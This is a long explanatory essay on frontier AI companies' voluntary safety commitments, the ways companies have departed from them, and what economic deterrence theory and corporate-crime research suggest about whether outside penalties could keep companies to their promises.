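# Can outside pressure deter frontier AI companies from breaking their safety commitments?

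## What frontier AI companies have promised, and the ways a promise is broken

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China build similar models. Since 2023, most of these companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, guard the models against theft, or hold a model back when its safeguards fall short.

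No law required most of these commitments when the companies made them. Companies have kept some of them, but they have also missed deadlines, released models that seemed to break their own rules, and rewritten the rules. Can people outside the companies impose consequences serious enough to stop this? Economists and criminologists have long asked the same question about polluters and price-fixers. Their answers depend on knowing what counts as an offence, which is less obvious for an AI company than for a firm that pours solvent into a river.

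### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and secure their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, mark AI-generated pictures and sound, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments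 were to research harms to society and to use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

This text would have been hard to enforce. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it didn't apply to the next release from a company trailing the leaders. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House also didn't set up any way to monitor whether the companies did what they had said.

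The British and South Korean governments obtained more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the big American developers along with xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. It had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories may change their approach later if they publicly explain what changed and why. They may also withhold details if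 publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. There are no penalties for breaking the commitments, and no inspector is appointed to check compliance.

A safety framework is a company's published plan that names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 with help from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described its core in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model.

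A company might choose as its tripwire a model's ability to talk a novice through making a biological weapon. Because nobody can safely test this directly, the company tests the model on easier stand-ins, such as hard biology questions, and treats a strong result as a warning. Once a model has the ability, the company may release it only if a determined user cannot extract the advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. If the company can do neither, it should not release the model or even keep it.

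Early frameworks differed in how specifically they committed a company to a response once a model reached a given level of risk. OpenAI graded each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical. It allowed itself to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and to develop a model further only if the risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" but left itself to choose the safeguards for them case by case. Outsiders could therefore check a release against OpenAI's framework, but had much less to check it against in the first version of Google's.

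Legislators have since built on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a framework. All three leave companies to write much of the content themselves. In China, seventeen firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of voluntary promises in December 2024, pledging to assess models for safety before making them public.

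### Five ways to depart from a promise

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment while the commitment is in force. This definition is deliberately narrow, so a company that withdraws a promise on Monday and acts against it on Tuesday has not breached it. Companies depart from their promises by openly violating them, missing deadlines, interpreting them in self-serving ways, withholding information they promised to disclose, or rewriting a promise before acting against its original terms. An outsider needs different evidence to prove each of these, and in the last case may have no breach to prove.

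The simplest way to break a commitment is open violation, where the company does what the commitment forbids on a plain reading. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually definite limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

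Gallagher, writing for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as coding models do. That bears on whether the exemption is wise, but the timing seems more damaging, because a company that meant to exempt coding models could have written the exemption into its framework a week earlier. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, one point under the limit. The model complies by its score alone, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether xAI made it more honest or tuned it to the test.

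xAI had already missed a deadline. The document it published in February 2025, in time for the French summit, was a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. Gallagher records no explanation from the company for the delay. The draft did its job all the same. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter post written from the summit, listed it next to the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and took the flurry of announcements as a sign that the industry was serious.

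By December 2025, only twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, even though deadlines should be the easiest promises to police. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhang and colleagues count eight defaulters because they include IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on its devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gathered every public version of every framework in September 2026 and still found frameworks from only twelve developers.

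It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise with no deadline, because a company that hasn't yet acted isn't late. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

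A company that writes its own rules is prone to self-serving interpretation, which means picking, out of several possible readings, the one under which it owes nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, notes that the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results. xAI's exemption for coding models may be an example of self-serving interpretation. Critics see another possible example in OpenAI's argument in February 2026 that "ambiguous" wording in its framework excused its GPT-5.3-Codex model from a safeguard.

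Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important steps, such as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think shows how interpretation and silence overlap. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini model reasons longer before answering. On 12 February, Google released a version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations whenever an update brings meaningful new capabilities or "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published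 any such evaluations.

A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch through additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a summary of the model's tests and limits). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

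The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra tests, it kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders could not see the results for a week. That would still be a minor lapse of sorts, because Google had promised in Seoul to be open about how it carries out its commitments, although it could contest even that by citing the exception for sensitive information. If Google did not test the new model properly before release, the breach is far more serious. Throughout that week, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

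A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development. But the rewrite can break another promise, because the Seoul signatories agreed to explain their changes publicly. Zhu compared successive versions of the twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' changelogs, marked-up drafts and announcements. On a strict standard, 64% of the material changes to commitments were missing from the company's own account (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). On a lenient standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general class of commitment affected, 30% were missing. Companies therefore disclosed about a third of all material changes in terms too general for a reader to identify the change. The study measures how openly companies revise their promises, and an undisclosed change does not necessarily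 weaken a commitment.

### What the scorecards measure

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how well companies have kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on every one. The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the mean was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

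A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence, in material it had itself published by 31 December 2024, that it had done the thing in question. They excluded leaks and press reports. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it, so the scores do not show that the companies broke about half their promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. They are especially likely to withhold details of how they protect model weights, because those details would help thieves. Some of the signatories also largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

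The low scores still suggest that breaches will be hard to deter. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, a team of researchers reviewing hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. A company that knows this has little reason to expect anyone to notice a lapse.

In one of the newer scorecards, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51%, so the low scores are not just the result of an impossible standard. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them, so even a company that scored 8% could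 be following its framework fully.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which covers conduct as well as documents. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from the five companies that replied. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinion more than measurement. A firmer finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable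 in its place.

Nobody can calculate a breach rate from these scorecards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists.

### Who can apply pressure from outside

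Outside pressure is any legal, financial or reputational consequence that people who do not run a company can impose on it for its conduct. Legislators can turn a promise into a legal duty, and regulators and state prosecutors can then seek fines or orders. Governments can also withhold contracts. Injured people, customers and shareholders can sue, and a voluntary promise may matter more in these lawsuits than it seems to. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do, so, as Wildeford points out, a practice that most of the industry has adopted can become the standard for the rest. Investors can sell their shares, and businesses that build on a company's models can switch to another supplier. Employees can also apply outside pressure, since few of them run the company and any of them can resign, protest or report what they have seen. Journalists,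 watchdog groups and campaigners mostly work by giving the others information and a reason to act.

Several of these people have already used their power over AI companies, though often for reasons other than a broken safety commitment. Families have sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 days after its public release, citing national security.

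Outsiders can also press companies to break their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. A company therefore has to weigh any penalty for breaking a promise against the losses these outsiders can impose for keeping it.

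## How a threatened penalty is supposed to change a company's decision

A company tempted to break a safety commitment can compare what it would gain with the penalty outsiders might impose. The basic result of deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth century, is that the company will keep the commitment if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. Most disputes are about what to include in the penalty and the gain.

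### From Beccaria to Becker

Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, a 1760s tract against cruel sentences, that a punishment works if it harms the offender more than the offender expects to gain from the crime. He counted the loss of that gain as part of the harm, and he allowed for the chance that the offender escapes punishment. He called any severity beyond that point tyrannical. He also thought certainty more useful than severity, because people fear even a small harm that they cannot avoid, while the hope of escape weakens their fear of a much larger one.

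Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) turned this into rules for legislators. He argued that the profit of an offence usually comes sooner than the punishment and is more certain, so legislators should raise the penalty the less certain it is and the longer it takes to arrive. Bentham thus let legislators make up for a lack of certainty with severity, whereas Beccaria preferred certain punishments to severe ones.

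Bentham expected readers to object that people acting on passion do not calculate. He answered that everyone calculates to some degree, and that people pursuing money do it most. If he was right, the theory should fit a company with a finance department better than it fits someone who gets into a fight in anger.

The modern form comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. In his model a person commits an offence when its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders need no peculiar psychology. They differ from other people in their costs and benefits. For a company that cares only about money, the model reduces to a short rule. Let B be the benefit of a breach, p the certainty of punishment and S its severity, all as the company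 sees them. The breach pays when

B > p × S

The company keeps the gain, B, whether or not anyone catches it. If an enforcer also takes the gain away, for instance by ordering the company to withdraw the model, that loss counts as part of S.

Besides a month's revenue, B can include customers who won't switch later, a head start on the next model, and avoiding investors' anger over a delay. S includes fines, damages, lost customers, and departing staff. Each of these penalties has its own probability, so strictly speaking the right-hand side is a sum of several such products.

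The certainty of punishment depends on whether someone notices the breach, an enforcer decides to act, and the case succeeds. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 60%, the overall chance of punishment is only 12%.

### A month's head start

Suppose, for illustration, that a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but to do so it must skip tests it has promised to run. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the company comes out $99 million ahead even if it is certain to be fined. If the fine is $1.5 billion, breaking the promise loses the company money on average once the chance of being fined exceeds one in fifteen, or about 6.7%.

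Bentham's argument for such a large fine was that a habitual offender has probably profited before without being caught, so the penalty should outweigh those earlier profits too. If enforcers catch a company one time in fifteen, it gains $100 million fifteen times, on average, for every fine it pays, and a fine of $1.5 billion takes back all of those gains.

A risk-neutral company cares only about the average outcome, so a 10% chance of losing $1.5 billion is as bad to it as a sure loss of $150 million. As long as the fine is larger than the gain, such a company treats the certainty and severity of a penalty as interchangeable, because doubling the probability of a fine adds as much to the expected penalty as doubling its size.

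The certainty of punishment cannot exceed 100%, so when the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain punishment leaves the breach profitable. Money spent on inspectors is then wasted until someone raises the penalty. (If discovery alone would drive away customers or staff, those losses are part of the penalty too.) The formula sets no limit on severity, but in practice legislators cap fines, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. With a 1% chance of punishment, the fine in the example would have to exceed $10 billion to make the breach unprofitable.

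If offenders are risk-neutral, Becker's model suggests that governments should set enormous fines and spend little on inspectors. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2008) explain why in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a dictionary entry surveying the field. Detection costs money, while a fine only transfers it. Whenever the fine is below its maximum, a government can therefore save money by raising it and catching fewer offenders, and still deter just as many. Taken literally, this would mean inspecting almost nobody and imposing ruinous fines on the few who are caught. Much of the later theory consists of reasons not to go that far.

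### Swiftness, and who learns from a penalty

Beccaria wanted punishment to follow a crime quickly because a short interval links the two in people's minds, so that they come to see the punishment as the crime's unavoidable effect. He thought this mattered most for people who act on their most immediate associations, and less for those who usually compare many things before deciding. A company with a legal department is probably in the second group, so by his reasoning the speed of a penalty would matter less for it.

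For such a company, the financial reason for swiftness matters more. Suppose the $1.5 billion fine arrives five years after the breach, and the company can earn 15% a year on the money in the meantime. On the day of release, the fine is worth about $750 million, half its face value, so the chance of being fined must double to about 13% to deter the breach.

A penalty can change the behaviour of the company that pays it (specific deterrence) and of companies that only hear about it (general deterrence). Beccaria wanted punishment to have the greatest possible effect on others with the least pain to the offender. General deterrence requires publicity, since a confidential settlement can deter only the company that signs it. It also requires other companies to notice the penalty, and Benjamin van Rooij and Adam Fine report in *How to Punish a Corporation* that companies often do not recognise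 even major enforcement cases. Frontier AI developers should be easier to reach than most companies because there are few of them and they watch each other closely, but their small number also means they will have few cases to learn from.

Beccaria also thought that people see the punishment for a great crime as remote and unlikely, and that publicly punishing small offences therefore does more to prevent great ones. On that view, a regulator should act against a company for a late safety report rather than wait until it skips a test for dangerous capabilities.

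### Why certainty might count for more

Companies act on the probability of a penalty as they perceive it, which may be far from the true one. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government can hire more inspectors and see no effect until potential offenders notice. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2021 handbook chapter, summarises studies of how well people know the penalties they face and reports that the average citizen has a reasonable idea of which punishments the law allows but estimates their actual probability and size badly. Young people and offenders do better on common offences such as drug use, presumably because they have seen what happens. If people learn the odds from experience, companies will learn very little from a fine that nobody has ever paid. Frequent enforcement would give them cases to learn from.

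People may also treat very small probabilities as zero. Van Rooij and Fine cite research suggesting that punishment starts to deter only above some threshold of certainty. In the example, a 1% chance of a $15 billion fine has an expected cost of $150 million, which should be enough to deter the company from releasing the model, but managers who treat the 1% as zero will release it anyway.

A company may also never have to pay a large penalty. Beccaria warned that when laws are too cruel, legislators have to change them or offenders go unpunished. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high, in which case raising S lowers p. If a regulator is half as likely to seek a $3 billion fine as a $1.5 billion one, doubling the fine doesn't increase the expected penalty. In *The Fairness of Sanctions*, Polinsky and Shavell (2000) add public opinion to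 the standard model and find that, because people see extreme sanctions as unfair, the best sanction is generally not extreme, and the best probability of imposing it may be higher to compensate. Even a penalty that a court has imposed may go unpaid. Van Rooij and Fine put collection rates well below half at several enforcement agencies, and at 4% for the US Department of Justice.

Discounting is a weaker reason to favor certainty over severity than it first appears. A longer prison sentence adds years at the end, and Polinsky and Shavell observe that people who discount the future heavily hardly count those years. A fine is usually paid all at once, so delay reduces the deterrent effect of certainty and severity equally. Discounting favors certainty only if companies fight large fines for longer than small ones, as seems likely, so that raising a fine also delays it.

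### Why severity might count for more with companies

Becker worked out exactly when certainty deters more than severity, and his answer does not favour certainty in the case of companies. Write the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − S) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence and U is the value the offender puts on a given income. Now compare a 1% increase in p with a 1% increase in S. A higher probability makes the offender more likely to lose the whole penalty, so its effect depends on how much each lost dollar hurts on average, [U(Y) − U(Y − S)] ÷ S. A higher penalty adds a few dollars to the end of the bill, so its effect depends on how much the last dollar hurts, which is the slope of U at Y − S.

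Raising a penalty deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising the chance of punishment by the same proportion, because every dollar hurts the same. The larger penalty deters a risk-averse offender more, because each dollar lost hurts more as the offender gets poorer. The higher chance of punishment deters more only if the offender likes risk. Becker knew that people with judicial experience thought certainty mattered more, and he concluded that, under this theory, most criminals must like risk.

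It is odd to assume that a large company prefers risk, even if burglars may. Investors who own shares in many firms can be roughly neutral about risk at any one of them. Executives whose careers and fortunes depend on a single firm probably dislike risk, particularly when a penalty could bankrupt it. The most plausible exception is a developer that is falling behind and running out of money, since a gamble may be its only way to catch up.

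Companies can also correct some of the errors that make a penalty's certainty matter more than its severity. If a board asks its lawyers about a 1% risk of a ruinous fine, they will not tell it the risk is zero. The statute states the maximum fine, but a company has to guess the probability of paying it. If companies resemble the citizens in the handbook chapter, they will notice a tenfold rise in the maximum sooner than a tenfold rise in inspections. Psychology and courtroom practice suggest that certainty deters more, while Becker's mathematics implies that severity deters more for any company that dislikes risk. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, so the answer has to come from studies of companies that regulators have inspected and fined.

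### Harm divided by probability

A penalty that always exceeds the gain stops every breach, including those that do more good than harm. Economists usually want a penalty that stops only the breaches that cause net harm. If a company always pays for the harm it causes, it will break a commitment only when its gain is larger than the harm. If it sometimes escapes payment, it will do so too often, and the remedy is to set the penalty at the harm, h, divided by the probability of paying, p. The expected penalty is then p × (h ÷ p) = h.

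The formula is essentially Bentham's, but economists and lawyers now associate it with Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998), which applied it to the damages that American courts can award on top of compensation. *Punitive Damages* argued that courts should ordinarily award these only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

Suppose releasing a month early, again worth $100 million, would cause $300 million in expected harm, and the company has a 20% chance of being held liable. The rule sets damages at $1.5 billion, so the company expects to pay $300 million, which is more than it would gain, and it waits. If the expected harm is only $40 million, damages fall to $200 million, the company expects to pay $40 million, and it releases the model. By the economists' standard, releasing is then the right decision, even though it breaks a promise.

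Richard Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) gives an example of what goes wrong when damages aren't divided by the chance of having to pay them. A firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it can alter its plant so that the leak would do only $5 million. The alteration saves society $10,000 on average. A firm that pays for every leak saves the same $10,000, so it makes the alteration whenever that costs less. If the firm has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it saves $2,500 on average, so it won't make an alteration that costs between $2,500 and $10,000, even though society would benefit. Multiplying the damages by four restores the incentive.

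Craswell argues that the multiplier is almost never necessary, because enforcers are usually less likely to punish a marginal offence than a serious one. Suppose the alteration also cuts the firm's chance of liability from 25% to 10%. Its expected bill then drops from $15,000 to $5,000, so it saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. An enforcer who reliably singles out the worst breaches can therefore use smaller penalties.

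For safety commitments, the hard part is estimating h, the harm. Skipping a test usually injures nobody at the time, but it raises the chance of a harm that could be enormous, and nobody can measure well by how much. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with punishing the spill that may follow. Punishing the act allows smaller penalties, which helps if the company could never pay for the disaster, but someone then has to estimate the harm the act was likely to cause.

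An enforcer could instead base the penalty on the company's gain. Polinsky and Shavell argue in separate work that harm is generally the better basis, because courts make mistakes. A company that saves $1,000 by omitting a precaution still profits if a court slightly underestimates the saving and sets the penalty at $900. If the omission did $10,000 of harm, a court that underestimated the harm by the same proportion would charge the company $9,000, which is still far more than it saved. This advantage shrinks when estimates of the harm could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as they could be for a frontier model.

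If the public only wants companies to keep their promises, the penalty can be set without knowing h. Craswell observes that when the law sets a clear standard and courts apply it without error, any penalty large enough to make companies comply will work. A penalty larger than necessary does no damage, because a company that complies never pays it.

Safety frameworks full of phrases like "as appropriate" do not meet that condition well. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. Suppose an enforcer investigates a company with probability p, wrongly clears a guilty company with probability a, and wrongly penalises an innocent one with probability c. Breaking the promise then adds only (1 − a − c) × p × S to the expected penalty, because the company might escape the penalty after a breach and might pay it without one. If a is 20% and c is 10%, deterring the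 company that faces a $1.5 billion fine requires a 9.5% chance of investigation, compared with 6.7% without mistakes.

### The argument in four premises

People who want to use outside pressure to make AI companies keep their commitments rely, usually without listing them, on four premises:

1. AI companies respond to expected penalties when they decide whether to keep a commitment.
2. The certainty of a penalty affects that decision more than its severity does.
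3. Outsiders now seldom catch and punish a company that breaks a commitment.
4. A given mechanism, such as a law, a lawsuit or a publicity campaign, would make punishment more certain.

They conclude that the mechanism would reduce breaches.

The $100 million example shows a gap in this argument. The mechanism could raise the certainty of a penalty from 5% to 95% without changing the company's decision, because the penalty is still smaller than the gain. The fourth premise therefore has to be that the penalty will be large enough as well as more certain, and that the company won't avoid it by rewriting the commitment first.

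With that repair, the second premise matters less than its prominence suggests. Making punishment more certain raises the expected penalty, whether or not making it more severe would raise it as much. The comparison matters mainly to someone deciding where to put limited effort, such as whether to fund inspectors or lobby for a higher maximum fine. The third premise is hard to test because a lack of punishments can mean either that companies escape detection or that they behave well.

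The most basic objection is to the first premise, because a company is made up of people with different incentives and information. A manager who wants to ship early may collect this year's bonus and leave before any fine is imposed. A lawyer who knows the odds of a fine may never hear that a test was skipped. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a fine often falls on shareholders and customers without further punishing the employees at fault.

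Economists argue that a company facing the right expected fine has a strong incentive to control its staff through contracts, monitoring and pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that it makes no difference whether the law fines the company or the employee, provided the two can shift the cost between them. The company can pay an employee's fine, or dock the pay of an employee whose conduct led to the company being fined.

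But no company can recover $1.5 billion from a product manager. Polinsky and Shavell accept that threatening employees with prison may be worthwhile for this reason, even when the company can pay its fine in full. The economists' reply also depends on someone senior to the manager wanting to avoid the breach, but at a frontier AI company, the chief executive may be the person pressing hardest for an early release.

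## Does certainty matter more than severity when the offender is a company?

The claim that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment rests mostly on research about street crime. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed that research in 2013. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, summarised his review for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), whose first point is that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Campaigners who want more inspections of companies often cite this conclusion, but fewer researchers have tested it on companies, and their results are much less consistent.

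### A finding about street crime

In *Deterrence*, a later chapter restating the review, Nagin points out that almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the first step towards punishment, the chance that the police catch the offender. He therefore claims only that the certainty of being caught deters, and says nobody has shown the same for policies that make prison more likely after an arrest. A watchdog group that exposes an AI company's breach supplies only the first step, catching the offender.

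Most of the evidence comes from changes in policing. During terror alerts in 2002 and 2003, police presence on the National Mall in Washington rose by about half, and crime fell. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence prevents crime. He found little strong evidence that arresting people afterwards deters others.

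Evidence from street patrols is an awkward basis for a theory about companies, because nobody patrols the meeting where managers decide to skip a test. The nearest equivalent would be an inspector who works inside the company. Even on the street, the effect of patrols depends on the crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less.

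The evidence that severe penalties deter little is also specific to its setting, since it comes largely from long prison sentences. Californians with two convictions for serious felonies faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, yet their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of similar people with one such conviction. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment.

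Nagin interprets these results as showing that each extra year deters less than the one before. But short sentences can deter. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of a brief jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. People paid because jail was both likely and unpleasant.

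A company facing a fine that is trivial next to its revenue is at the low end of Nagin's curve, where extra severity adds the most deterrence. His review is a good argument against lengthening a 20-year sentence to 25 years, but it gives no reason to expect that raising a trivial corporate fine would fail.

### The Campbell review

Van Rooij and Fine warn against assuming that research on street crime applies to corporate misconduct, and point instead to the work of Sally Simpson, a criminologist at the University of Maryland. In 2014 Simpson and colleagues published *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the first systematic review of whether legal measures deter corporate crime. They wrote it for the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews evidence on social policy. A 2021 handbook chapter with the same title is a separate work.

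Simpson and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, though many lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect. They sorted the measures into types, including:

- laws, such as a new statute against accounting fraud;
- punitive sanctions, such as fines, prosecutions and jail sentences;
- regulatory policy, meaning inspections, agency budgets and other things that make discovery more likely;
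- multiple treatments, where a study blended several measures into one.

They also separated studies of individuals, companies and geographic areas, and distinguished studies of a single point in time from those that followed offenders over time.

Of the review's categories, regulatory policy is the closest match to the certainty of being caught. Punitive sanctions are a poor match for severity because that category covers the likelihood of prosecution as well as the size of the fine. The review therefore cannot compare certainty with severity directly, but it can show whether efforts to find offences have a better record than efforts to punish them.

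Of the 25 average effects that Simpson and colleagues counted, 16 pointed towards deterrence and only four were statistically significant. The count of 16 is weak evidence, because 25 coin tosses produce at least 16 heads about one time in nine. Even if none of the measures worked, about one of the 25 effects would probably be significant by chance. Two of the four significant effects came from regulatory policy and two from multiple treatments. None came from punitive sanctions, whether in studies of individuals, companies or areas.

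Some studies compared two groups of companies, and their effect is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Others measured a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In both cases, a positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Type of study | Effects averaged | Mean effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Groups, snapshot | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
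| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, snapshot | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Groups, snapshot | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | Groups, snapshot | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, snapshot | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Groups, over time | 2 | 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 |
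| Regulatory policy | Correlation, over time | 4 | −0.169 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| Multiple treatments | Correlation, snapshot | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The interval for punitive sanctions, −1.10 to 1.50, is compatible with a huge deterrent effect, no effect, or a huge increase in offending. It therefore doesn't prove that punishment fails. The ten correlational studies are more informative, and they are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one.

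The figures for inspection and regulation contradict each other. A difference of 0.871 standard deviations is large, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.40 if the two groups are the same size. But in the eighteen studies that measured correlations directly, the average correlation was slightly below zero. The review's chapters also disagree, since the results chapter reports that the 0.871 difference was significant and the closing chapter says no company-level effect of regulatory policy was.

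Simpson and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, more regulation may provoke defiance, and they call this conjecture. It seems more likely that much of the gap comes from how regulators choose which companies to inspect. They send inspectors where they expect trouble, so the worst companies receive the most inspections, and data from a single point in time then show more offending where there are more inspections. Nagin describes the same problem in early research on prisons, where crime rates and punishments influenced each other and nobody could tell cause from effect.

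The small positive result for multiple treatments, 0.114, has attracted more interest than it justifies. A correlation of that size accounts for just over 1% of the variation in offending. Despite its name, the category also includes studies that combined several measures into one index, for instance by adding managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution to their answers about the likelihood of inspection. Adding up several imprecise answers cancels some of the noise and can strengthen a correlation, even if no regulator combined any treatments. The finding is therefore weak evidence for mixing inspections, advice and penalties, though that policy may have other merits.

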